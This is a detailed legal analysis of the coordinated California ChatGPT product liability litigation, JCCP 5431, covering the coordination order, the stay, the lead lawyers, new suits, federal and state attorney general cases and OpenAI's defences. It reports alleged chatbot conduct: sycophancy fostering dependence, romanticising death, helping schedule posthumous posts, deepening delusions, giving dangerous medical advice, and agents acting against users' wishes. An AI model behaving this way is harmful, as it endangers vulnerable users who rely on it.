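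These suits match the petition's description less closely than the original eight. The petitioners' lawyers had described a group of consumers harmed by their own use of one product, all suing the same defendants. Adams never used ChatGPT, so an on-screen warning could not have reached her, and the bank also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. The lawyers had also written that all the harm arose in or after April 2025. Jacquez says his first ChatGPT-related hospital stay was in September 2024, although he says his worst crisis followed the April 2025 memory upgrade, which Allan Brooks also blames.

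Gordon died in autumn 2025, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model. CBS News reports that he used "ChatGPT 4", which probably means GPT-4o, since Dupré reports that OpenAI quickly restored that model after users protested its removal. If so, Gray's lawyers can ask why OpenAI brought it back, a decision that came too late to have affected Adam Raine or Brooks.

But the new suits strengthened the case for having one judge. Without coordination, judges in four counties instead of two could have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, and the next plaintiff could have filed in a fifth.

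The late notices left little time for objections. Papers supporting or opposing coordination were due on 16 January, and three of the four notices came after that. OpenAI, a defendant in all four suits, was among those required to give notice, but Murphy recorded when he received the notices and not who sent them.

Murphy declined to treat a fifth suit, by Taylor Rose Knowlton, as an included action "at this time" and left the matter to the coordination trial judge. The petitioners had listed the suit in a spreadsheet of updated cases that they emailed to the court before the hearing. Murphy wrote in a footnote to his San Francisco Superior Court order that he had received nothing else to show that anyone had given proper notice under rule 3.531, which covers new suits filed while a petition is pending.

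The notice matters even though nobody seems to have doubted that the suit was similar to the others. Coordination can move a suit to another county and halt it, and the notice, unlike an email to the court, tells the other parties that this may happen while they can still object. The consequence for Knowlton was modest, because the suit could still join later as an add-on case. Until then, Murphy's stay did not apply to it.

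### Who supported coordination and who opposed it

The plaintiffs in seven suits wanted the petition granted, and defendants OpenAI and Sam Altman filed a brief supporting it. Matthew Raine and First County Bank filed an opposition. Murphy recorded no position from DeCruise, Gray, Jacquez or Microsoft.

Jay Edelson, whose firm represented the Raines, was also the bank's lead lawyer. This fits the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), which reports "objections from one plaintiffs' lawyer". The plaintiffs were therefore divided by law firm, with the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project on one side and Edelson's firm, which had parted ways with the Tech Justice Law Project, on the other.

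Murphy did not summarise either side's arguments in his order. The Volokh Conspiracy published the order with the petitioners' memorandum, but not OpenAI's brief or the opposition. The reasons suggested below are therefore inferences from the parties' circumstances and their filings elsewhere.

OpenAI's reasons are easier to guess. In March 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a separate suit over the same killing. It argued that the suit would waste court resources and produce piecemeal litigation that duplicated the state proceeding, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). OpenAI wrote this after Murphy's order and partly because of it, but it would have had the same interest in January. With one judge, it could argue each legal defence once, and its engineers would be less likely to face the same questions in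 four counties.

Coordination was also risky for OpenAI, because a single adverse ruling could now affect every suit, but the company evidently thought the risk worth taking. It could support coordination without accepting that ChatGPT had affected all the users in the same way. In the Raine suit it had already relied on a teenager's history of suicidal thoughts, and it could still make similar arguments about each of the other users.

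OpenAI may also have wanted to slow the litigation. It had filed a motion for a stay, which suggests that at least one suit was moving faster than the company liked. This was most likely the Raines' suit, since it was ten weeks older than the other seven in the petition.

The Raines probably had reason to object to coordination because of the delay. They had already amended their complaint and received OpenAI's defence. In the Ford litigation, Justice Grimes had warned about adding suits to a coordination when lawyers have already done extensive work on them and they may have trial dates. She wrote that this may cause "costly duplication of efforts and delay in resolution of those cases", according to a passage quoted on Trellis, a legal research site. The Raines could have cited this warning, but it would have given them limited support because their suit was five months old at the hearing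 and Murphy's order contains no sign that it had a trial date.

The bank is unlikely to have relied on the same argument, because its suit was only seven weeks old. It had a better argument that its case was different, because a jury would have to consider what OpenAI owed to someone who was never its customer. That question does not arise when the injured person was the user. In *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), Edelson told Courthouse News that the case would have a wider impact because AI had drawn mentally unstable people into conspiracies that endangered "innocent third parties". The bank also says that OpenAI refused to give it the full record of Soelberg's chats, which would give it good reason to dislike any halt while it waited for them.

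Control of the litigation may have mattered as much as either of these points. Both of Edelson's suits were already in San Francisco, where he could run them side by side without coordination. In a coordinated proceeding, his two clients would share a judge and a timetable with the seven petitioners, whose lawyers also expected to file more suits. The trial judge could choose some lawyers to act for the rest, and Edelson might not be among them.

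None of these objections was likely to succeed after the breast implant decision, in which Justice Froehlich had accepted some delay and left the coordinating judge to deal with unusual suits. Murphy could therefore grant the petition without deciding whether the bank's suit was unusual. The objectors could still ask to leave the proceeding later, but leaving over another party's objection would be harder than staying out would have been.

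### The order of 3 February

Murphy appears to have announced his decision at the hearing. The Daily Journal reported on Monday 2 February that he had ordered coordination on Friday 30 January. He signed the written order on Tuesday 3 February. Most of its four pages identify the suits and the parties.

#### Complexity and the seven factors

Murphy decided the two main questions in one sentence, finding that the suits were complex cases under rule 3.400 and "an appropriate matter for coordination" under sections 404 and 404.1. He did not say whether he accepted the argument that they were a mass tort or relied on the novelty of the law or the amount of evidence.

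He didn't work through the seven factors in section 404.1 either. In the order, he didn't mention witnesses, the courts' calendars or the danger of inconsistent rulings, and he didn't answer the objection that the Raines' suit was further along. Tech Justice Law Project wrote afterwards that the court had found common questions of law and fact, which is a fair reading because suits can't be coordinated without a common question. But Murphy didn't identify the common questions or say that they predominated, which was the petition's weakest claim as far as a trial was concerned.

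Section 404.1 requires a judge to consider the factors but does not mention written reasons. The order's brevity is also understandable given that the defendants and most of the plaintiffs agreed. But the judge did not explain to the Raines and the bank why their objections had failed. The lack of reasons would also have made the order hard to challenge in a higher court, because California's appeal courts generally presume that a judge who gave no reasons applied the law correctly.

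Because the order gives no reasons, the list of included suits is a better guide to which later suits belong in the proceeding. Murphy included suits involving users who died and users who survived, people with and without a known history of mental illness, and a woman who had never opened ChatGPT. In light of the Ford decision, a party who wants to keep a later suit out of JCCP 5431 would have to explain why it differs more from the twelve suits than they differ from one another.

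#### San Francisco and the First Appellate District

Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site, again without giving a reason. San Francisco and Los Angeles had five suits each, but OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, both objectors had sued there, and Alameda is close by.

Tech Justice Law Project announced that the proceedings "will be centralized" in San Francisco, but at that point this was only a recommendation. Section 404.3 of the California Code of Civil Procedure is not entirely clear about who makes the final choice of site. It says the Chair of the Judicial Council assigns a judge to hear the suits "in the site or sites the assigned judge finds appropriate", and "assigned judge" could mean either the motion judge or the trial judge. The Judicial Council treats the motion judge's choice as only a recommendation.

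The twelve suits came from three appellate districts: the First (San Francisco and Alameda), the Second (Los Angeles), and the Fourth (San Diego). Murphy chose the First as the reviewing court. The five Los Angeles plaintiffs and DeCruise would therefore have to take any challenge to a court that would not otherwise have heard their cases. The First District also does not have to follow other districts' decisions, including the two that the petitioners relied on, the breast implant decision from the Fourth and the Ford decision from the Second.

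#### The stay

Murphy halted all twelve suits until a coordination trial judge was assigned. The suits would have stopped anyway once the petitioners filed the order in them, but Murphy added instructions about what the lawyers could and could not do in the meantime.

He made one exception for parties that had already begun discovery and disagreed about whether the responses were sufficient. They still had to "meet and confer in good faith", meaning try to resolve the dispute between themselves. But Murphy barred all discovery motions for the time being, so if the talks failed, a party could not ask for a court order requiring better answers, as it ordinarily could.

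The exception suggests that discovery had started in at least one suit, contrary to what the petitioners had written in November, but Murphy's phrase "to the extent the parties have engaged in discovery" leaves open whether it had. If there was such a dispute, it was most likely in the Raines' suit.

Murphy also barred "further proceedings on pleading challenges", including demurrers, in which a defendant argues that a complaint fails in law even if its facts are true. This prevented a judge in Los Angeles or San Diego from ruling on OpenAI's legal defences in the last weeks before one judge took over all the suits. Such a ruling would have created the inconsistency that the petitioners had warned about.

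Murphy was due to hear OpenAI's motion for a stay on 19 February, but he took it off the calendar as moot because the suits were already stayed. OpenAI therefore got a stay without having to persuade him, and the plaintiffs lost the chance to argue against the motion. The stay would end when a trial judge was assigned, so OpenAI would have to ask again if it wanted a longer one.

### Why reports give 10, 12 or 13 cases

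Murphy's order covers twelve suits, the eight in the petition and the four added in January. The Volokh Conspiracy and The National Law Review give the same number. So does MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), although it wrongly describes all twelve as wrongful death suits. Seven concern a death, and the other five were brought by Madden, Brooks, Irwin, DeCruise and Jacquez over their own injuries.

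The Daily Journal counted 13 suits in its report of 2 February, the day before Murphy signed the order. The extra suit was probably Knowlton's, which was on the petitioners' spreadsheet and would bring the total to 13. A reporter relying on that list would not have known that Murphy would exclude one of the suits in a footnote.

The figure of ten, which comes from Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026), is harder to explain. The report, dated 12 March, describes "an initial batch of 10 actions" and attributes the decision to the Judicial Council, but Murphy made it. The number of suits before him was never ten, since it rose from eight to nine with the notice of 2 January, to eleven on 26 January and to twelve on 29 January. Leaving out the two suits whose plaintiffs objected would give ten, but Murphy included both.

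## February to December 2026: a trial judge, lead lawyers and more cases

After Judge Murphy's order, the twelve suits went to Ethan P. Schulman, a judge in San Francisco, the site Murphy had recommended. Such appointments usually take about three weeks, and Schulman was in charge by early August 2026 at the latest. He already had experience with large coordinated proceedings, including one in which hundreds of passengers accuse Uber of failing to protect them from sexual assault by drivers.

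The stay in Murphy's San Francisco Superior Court order, which barred discovery motions and demurrers, ended when Schulman was appointed. The suits remained paused, however, because the coordination rules also stay each one until the trial judge directs otherwise. Schulman had to decide which steps to restart and in what order. Judges in complex cases often postpone discovery and demurrers until the first conference so that lawyers don't argue the same point in several suits before there is a common timetable.

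If the appointment took the usual three weeks, the first conference was due by about 10 April. The court does not seem to have approved lead lawyers for the plaintiffs until around the beginning of August. Other work can go on without them, but no lawyer has authority to negotiate a timetable for all the plaintiffs until a judge appoints leaders. By early August, the Raines, who had opposed coordination, had been waiting more than eleven months since filing their suit.

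### The plaintiffs' lead lawyers

Schulman approved a team of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (4 August 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed this structure. One co-lead is Rachel Lanier, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Her firm also represents the Shamblins. Lanier had recently co-led the trial team in a suit against Meta and YouTube that ended in a $6 million verdict. That suit was also part of a California coordination proceeding, which concerned social media addiction.

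California's coordination rules define only one of the three roles, liaison counsel, who receives notices and documents from the court, distributes them to the other lawyers on the same side, and speaks for that side at hearings. Any party may still present a different position. Judges have borrowed the other two roles from federal multidistrict litigation, and the order that appoints the lawyers sets the limits of their powers.

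Co-lead counsel usually make the decisions that affect every plaintiff, including which motions to file and what to argue in them, which of OpenAI's records to demand, who questions each OpenAI witness, and which scientists to hire as experts. A steering committee advises them, does much of the work and often advances the costs. Firms have a financial reason to seek these roles because they may later recover those costs, and a fee for the common work, from other plaintiffs' settlements or awards.

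A family that hired a different firm keeps its own lawyer, but that lawyer has less to decide. If the co-leads have already questioned an engineer about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the family's lawyer will normally have to rely on that testimony. The family may also lose a legal point that the co-leads argue badly. Its lawyer still handles issues specific to the family, such as medical records and proof that ChatGPT caused the injury. The co-leads cannot settle the family's claim, because only the client can accept an offer.

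The lead lawyers' choices could favour some plaintiffs over others. The Raine and Lacey families can argue that OpenAI should have warned parents, but that argument doesn't help a 48-year-old man with delusions about mathematics. First County Bank, which sued on behalf of a woman who never used ChatGPT, needs a ruling that OpenAI owed a duty to people other than its users. Most other plaintiffs don't need that ruling, so the lead lawyers might reasonably give it low priority. The bank's lawyer would then have to raise the issue separately.

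Schulman told the lawyers that he expected them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and to avoid duplicating effort and expense. He said he would restructure the team if they did not cooperate. Judges often give such warnings, but the lawyers in this litigation had already disagreed about whether to have a coordinated proceeding and about who had built the Raine suit. Their joint proposal suggests that they had at least agreed on how to divide the posts. Duplicated work was also a risk because the team was large for its caseload, with eleven posts for about 19 suits.

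### From 12 suits to 33

The figure of 19 comes from The Lanier Law Firm's announcement, which is undated but must have followed the leadership order. By 1 December the number was 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The proceeding therefore gained seven suits in roughly its first six months and 14 in the next four.

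The Focal is a small local news site, and its article has much in common with *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day by KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. The figure of 33 is plausible, however. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) credit Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) with a dozen earlier suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and four more on 14 October. Not all of these were in the proceeding at the time, but if all 16 joined, only about half of the 33 would have had to come from other firms.

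#### How a suit joins

Murphy's order covered only the suits before him, so each later suit needs an order from Schulman to join the proceeding. The first suit on Schulman's list was Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which Murphy had left out for lack of proper notice.

Under section 404.4 and rule 3.544, anyone who wants to add a suit sends Schulman a request with evidence that the suit meets the standards for coordination. The Chair of the Judicial Council receives a copy but does not have to approve the request. Other parties have ten days after service to give notice that they oppose the request, and 15 days after that notice to submit their arguments and evidence. Schulman can choose whether to hold a hearing. If nobody objects within the ten days, he can decide from the written filings alone.

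In large proceedings, judges often simplify this further by letting a lawyer add a suit with a short notice, which takes effect unless someone objects by a deadline. Neither side has much reason to object when the suit resembles those already in the proceeding. OpenAI supported coordination from the start, and the firms that petitioned for it file many of the new suits.

#### The Habib suit

On 14 October, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed a suit in San Francisco for Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Rabieh in Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias had died in April 2026. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit and said it was "anticipated to join" the coordinated cases. Although Schulman sits in the same court, the suit did not join his proceeding automatically. The Focal listed it among the 33 coordinated suits on 1 December, so it was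 included within 48 days of filing. That is enough time for a request, the ten days for objections and an order, but leaves little time for a contested hearing.

According to The Focal, Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The complaint alleges that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT allegedly began acting as a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas unprompted and later romanticised death. The family says that when Mathias wrote about suicide in late March, the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. On 22 April it allegedly helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

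His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The theme was clearly prominent, but the count doesn't show whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to it. Mathias had brought up the book himself, so the full record of the conversations will be important in assessing the allegation that ChatGPT led him there. Tech Justice Law also writes that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI has fewer alternative explanations than in the Raine suit, where it has pointed to suicidal thoughts that began before Adam Raine used ChatGPT.

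#### Hill, Works, Gates and Hebert

Tech Justice Law announced two other suits alongside Habib's, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, both filed with the law firm McKool Smith. Hill and Works say that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Bernard and Hendrix list a fourth suit from the same day, brought by James Gates. Tech Justice Law expected Hill's and Works's suits to join the proceeding too. If they followed Habib's timetable, they are among the 33.

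Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, filed a 54-page complaint in San Francisco on 6 May 2026 without a lawyer, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. He had spent months asking firms that represented plaintiffs in the coordinated suits to take his case, but none did. He alleges that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm between March and August 2025. In the worst episode, in May, GPT-4o allegedly told him to lock down his home while he had a gun. He also says he wrote to OpenAI four times between June and August to report that he was suicidal, but received no reply.

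Hebert filed his suit as related to JCCP 5431. This notifies the court that the suits overlap, but adding his to the proceeding still requires an order from Schulman. The suit is an easy candidate because it concerns GPT-4o, names OpenAI and Altman, and makes the same core claims as the others. It also claims intentional infliction of emotional distress. If it joins, the co-leads will argue the common questions for Hebert as well, but he would still have to prove his own injury and its cause himself, including the medical evidence.

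Other new suits follow the pattern of the first twelve. In June, a Canadian mother sued in California state court over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder sued in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Both could have been among the suits that joined in the autumn.

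### Beyond GPT-4o and suicide

In November 2025 the petitioners' lawyers argued that all eight suits concerned the same version of the same product. That is no longer true of the whole proceeding. Mathias Habib's conversations about suicide took place more than seven months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model. Unless he deliberately chose an older model, he was using one that OpenAI released after the deaths in the first eight suits. When Tech Justice Law announced his suit, it still described the coordinated litigation as concerning "GPT-4o's design and deployment".

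The change affects which evidence and arguments the plaintiffs can share. One of their strongest common allegations is that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. Evidence of this would do little to prove a defect in a model that came out more than a year later, so the Habib family will need the test records for that model. But the family has a better argument about what OpenAI knew. By March 2026 the company had been defending a suit over a teenager's suicide for seven months, so it could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. OpenAI can answer that it used those months to add safeguards for teenagers, including parental controls. Jurors would then have to decide whether those safeguards were good enough, a question that does not arise in Adam Raine's case.

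The legal claims have also widened. Tech Justice Law's October suits include invasion of privacy, which was not among the claims in the first eight. In most of the earlier complaints, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to recognise a crisis. Hebert can argue that the company's staff had his letters, so his case raises the question of what a company must do when a user tells it directly that he is in danger.

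Two suits over medical advice differ more from the original group. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covered his suit in July. In late October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, which they say amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

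Both suits are in California state court, so Schulman can add them, but it is unclear whether anyone has asked him to. The argument for adding them is that they raise some of the same legal questions, above all whether ChatGPT is a product. The facts overlap much less. A user can follow bad medical advice without being lonely, deluded or dependent on a chatbot, and the experts would be neurologists and lung specialists instead of psychiatrists. OpenAI's records on how it tested medical answers would be largely separate from its records on suicide and emotional reliance. Schulman could reasonably include the suits for the early legal rulings and send them back to their home courts for trial, or leave them out.

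#### Microsoft's place in the proceeding

Microsoft became a defendant on 11 December 2025, when First County Bank filed its suit (Fortune, 2025). Edelson PC (2026), the bank's law firm, describes the suit as the first wrongful death case against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft. The company entered the coordinated proceeding when Murphy included the bank's suit in his order of 3 February. By August, MLex was describing the whole litigation as against OpenAI and Microsoft.

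Coordination does not make a company a defendant in suits that do not name it. Hebert, for example, sued four OpenAI companies and Altman, but not Microsoft. To seek money from Microsoft, he would have to amend his complaint and explain what Microsoft did wrong. Microsoft still has an interest in the common rulings, because a decision that ChatGPT is a product would also apply in the bank's suit, which does name Microsoft. The company will want to be heard before Schulman decides that question.

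### Suits in federal court

Coordination covers only suits in California's state courts. Many plaintiffs can stay out of JCCP 5431 by suing in a nearby federal court, because federal courts can hear state-law disputes between people or companies from different states or countries if enough money is at stake. A company sued in its home state's courts, as OpenAI is here, generally cannot move the suit to federal court merely because the plaintiff lives elsewhere, so families from Texas and Lebanon can keep their suits in JCCP 5431.

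#### The Lyons suit

The clearest example concerns the same two deaths as the suit by First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. The estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued separately in the federal court for Northern California on 29 December 2025 (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025). His estate alleges that ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and himself.

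On 13 April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or halt the suit, finding "substantial doubt" that the state suit would resolve the federal claims. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) gives the same reason. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the parties differ because the federal suit is on behalf of the son's estate.

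The ruling is consistent with the general principle that federal courts must normally decide the cases properly before them, even if a state court is hearing an overlapping one. The US Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception in *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976), but the federal appeals court for California does not apply it when there is substantial doubt that the state case will resolve the whole federal case.

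There was good reason for doubt. A state jury could decide that OpenAI owed no duty to Adams, since she never used ChatGPT, without deciding what it owed to her son, who did. Even if the jury found that the chatbot had not worsened his delusions, his estate could probably still try to prove that it had, because the estate was not a party to the state suit.

OpenAI now has to defend two suits over the same evening's events, before different judges and on different schedules. It had warned Seeborg about this duplication. The judges can reduce it by sharing testimony and coordinating their calendars informally, but neither can require the other to follow his rulings.

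#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 29 April, families of the dead and injured filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman that include a product liability claim. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the families filed in federal court in San Francisco, so these suits are outside the coordinated proceeding.

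Edelson PC, which represents the families, says in its account of the complaints that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". A safety team reviewed it and urged the company's leaders to notify the Canadian police. The leaders allegedly overruled the team and closed the account, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly shortly before the families sued. More suits followed, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a new allegation that officials responsible for public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team. OpenAI disputes that account of its decisions.

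The families mainly accuse OpenAI's staff of failing to act on a specific warning, whereas most plaintiffs in JCCP 5431 complain of how ChatGPT behaves. A state judge might still have coordinated the families' suits, since Murphy had accepted the bank's suit over a killing. But Edelson's firm, which had opposed coordination for the Raines and the bank, chose federal court. Whatever its reasons, the firm can run those seven suits there without the leadership team that Schulman approved.

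### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the day the Habib family sued, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. But no procedure exists for moving a suit from an Iowa court to a California one for coordination. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts outside California had such cases.

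The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples. Like the private plaintiffs, they argue that sycophancy and imitation of human emotion keep users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action had raised that issue in federal court in Northern California a day earlier. Some of the complaints also describe AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, acting against their users' wishes. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested such agents.

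A state attorney general enforcing a consumer protection law can usually win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product injured a particular person. The plaintiffs before Schulman, by contrast, have to prove that ChatGPT caused each death or breakdown.

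## The legal defences one judge will rule on for every case

Schulman does not appear to have ruled on any of OpenAI's main defences by early December 2026. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal still described the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as central to the suits. Information about the defences therefore comes from OpenAI's filings and from earlier litigation over chatbots and social media.

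### What the parties have filed

OpenAI filed its answer, or formal response, to the Raines' suit on 25 November 2025. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, an automated news summary, the company and Sam Altman issued a general denial. Their defences included lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse, and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. They also gave the court complete transcripts of Adam Raine's chats under seal.

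OpenAI did not give up its legal objections by answering. After an answer, a defendant in California can still argue that a complaint fails as a matter of law by filing a motion for judgment on the pleadings, which a judge decides by much the same test as a demurrer. Less is known about the other suits. Murphy's order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) barred "further proceedings on pleading challenges", and the word "further" suggests that OpenAI had already filed a demurrer in at least one of those suits.

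Schulman began planning the litigation at a hearing on 24 July 2026. Plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. That forecast was too high, at least for the autumn, since the proceeding had 33 suits on 1 December. The latest order to attract press coverage, issued in early August, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers and did not concern the merits.

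The plaintiffs do not appear to have filed a master complaint, a single document containing the allegations and claims common to all the suits. Each plaintiff would adopt it in a short-form complaint and add personal details. Plaintiffs did this in the coordinated litigation over social media addiction in Los Angeles County Superior Court, where Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on one demurrer to the master complaint and three short-form complaints (*Social Media Cases*, 2023). Schulman could do the same, or hear demurrers to a few typical complaints and apply the results to the rest.

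Because a demurrer takes the alleged facts as true, the judge could use one to rule early on whether the law treats a chatbot as a product, but could hardly use it to decide whether Adam Raine's conversations caused his death. The sealed transcripts will matter more at summary judgment, when a judge looks at evidence, or at trial.

### Product or service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" because strict product liability does not cover services. California's courts developed this form of liability case by case, and no statute defines "product" for this purpose. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that a pharmacist who dispenses a prescription drug mainly provides a service, even though the customer leaves with the drug. OpenAI could argue that its users likewise pay for help and receive only answers composed for them on its computers.

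But a pharmacist exercises professional judgement for one customer at a time. OpenAI distributes the same software to all its users, who numbered over 700 million a week in August 2025, according to the petitioners' memorandum. Strict liability exists largely because the maker of a mass-market item can test it, change it and spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, and OpenAI can do all three.

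#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling for the plaintiffs comes from a Florida suit against Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed it in October 2024 for Megan Garcia over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations.

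Conway's ruling applied Florida law and decided only whether the suit could go forward. A journalist's description of it as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", quoted in George Mason University's slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), therefore overrates it. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, and in January 2026 the parties told her they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the case and no appeal court will review her ruling.

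#### The social media rulings

Two California trial court rulings support OpenAI's position. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), the sister of a murdered federal security officer sued Meta, alleging that Facebook had brought his killers together. An Alameda judge dismissed her negligent design claim, reasoning in a passage quoted by The National Law Review that Facebook, as a platform that "connects its users", was more like a service than a product. The result helps OpenAI more than the reasoning does, because ChatGPT does not connect its users with one another, and OpenAI's own model writes the replies that the plaintiffs complain about.

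Kuhl's ruling of October 2023 is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. She was also in charge of a California coordination, and the plaintiffs before her had attacked the design of the platforms, such as endless feeds, instead of particular posts. She still dismissed their product liability claims because she was not persuaded that rules made for tangible goods should extend to an interactive experience that differs from one user to the next. A chatbot's replies differ even more from user to user. In May 2026, Google made a similar argument in a federal suit over another man's suicide, that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

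A month after Kuhl's ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reached a different result in the federal social media litigation in Northern California. She asked whether each challenged feature resembled part of a tangible product, rather than labeling a whole platform a product or a service. Parental controls and screen-time limits passed this test because physical goods have long had locks and timers.

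This approach would suit several allegations against ChatGPT. A mechanism that ends a conversation about self-harm, or alerts a parent, is easy to compare with a safety catch. A sentence that romanticises death is more like a passage in a book, and courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in books as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, though it suggested that software might be treated differently.

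Sycophancy could be classed as either product design or expression. The plaintiffs call it a design defect because OpenAI produced it through training, but it harms users only through the words on the screen. If Schulman treats it as a tendency of the machine, the central allegation in most of the suits can support a product claim. If he treats it as opinions expressed in conversations, the plaintiffs are left with other features, such as memory and the lack of a cut-off.

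OpenAI could also argue that nobody designed any particular reply. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model produces certain words rather than others. This makes it harder for a plaintiff who has to show what a safer design would have done. But it is a poor reason to say that there was no design, because OpenAI chose what to reward in training, what to test and when to release the model.

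#### Which of these rulings bind Schulman

None of the four rulings on chatbots and social media binds Schulman. A California trial judge must follow the California Supreme Court, the published decisions of the Court of Appeal and, on federal questions, the US Supreme Court. He may find the decisions of other trial judges and lower federal courts persuasive, but he does not have to follow them. The higher courts have not decided whether a chatbot is a product, so Schulman can decide that question himself.

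A federal judge may rule first. The suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate also includes strict liability claims against OpenAI (Daily Journal, 2026), and Judge Seeborg has let it continue. Seeborg's view of California law would carry some weight with Judge Schulman but would not bind him.

Schulman seems more likely to follow Kuhl's decision if he looks at what other California judges have done, and *Garcia* if he looks for the closest facts. The facts are the better guide here, because Kuhl and the *Jacobs* court both dealt with companies that mostly displayed other people's words. The plaintiffs have also prepared for a ruling that ChatGPT is a service. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from one of the newer San Francisco suits, adds a claim for negligent undertaking, which can succeed even then. This claim applies when someone takes on a task to protect another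 person and performs it carelessly.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts apply it to private lawsuits because a damages award can deter speech as effectively as a fine. For this defence, OpenAI must show that ChatGPT's output counts as protected speech and that the protection extends to speech that allegedly contributed to a death.

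A chatbot has no rights of its own, so a company has to rely on someone else's. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* fairly calls this a "punt". She left the company free to raise the point again with more evidence, but the settlement then ended the case.

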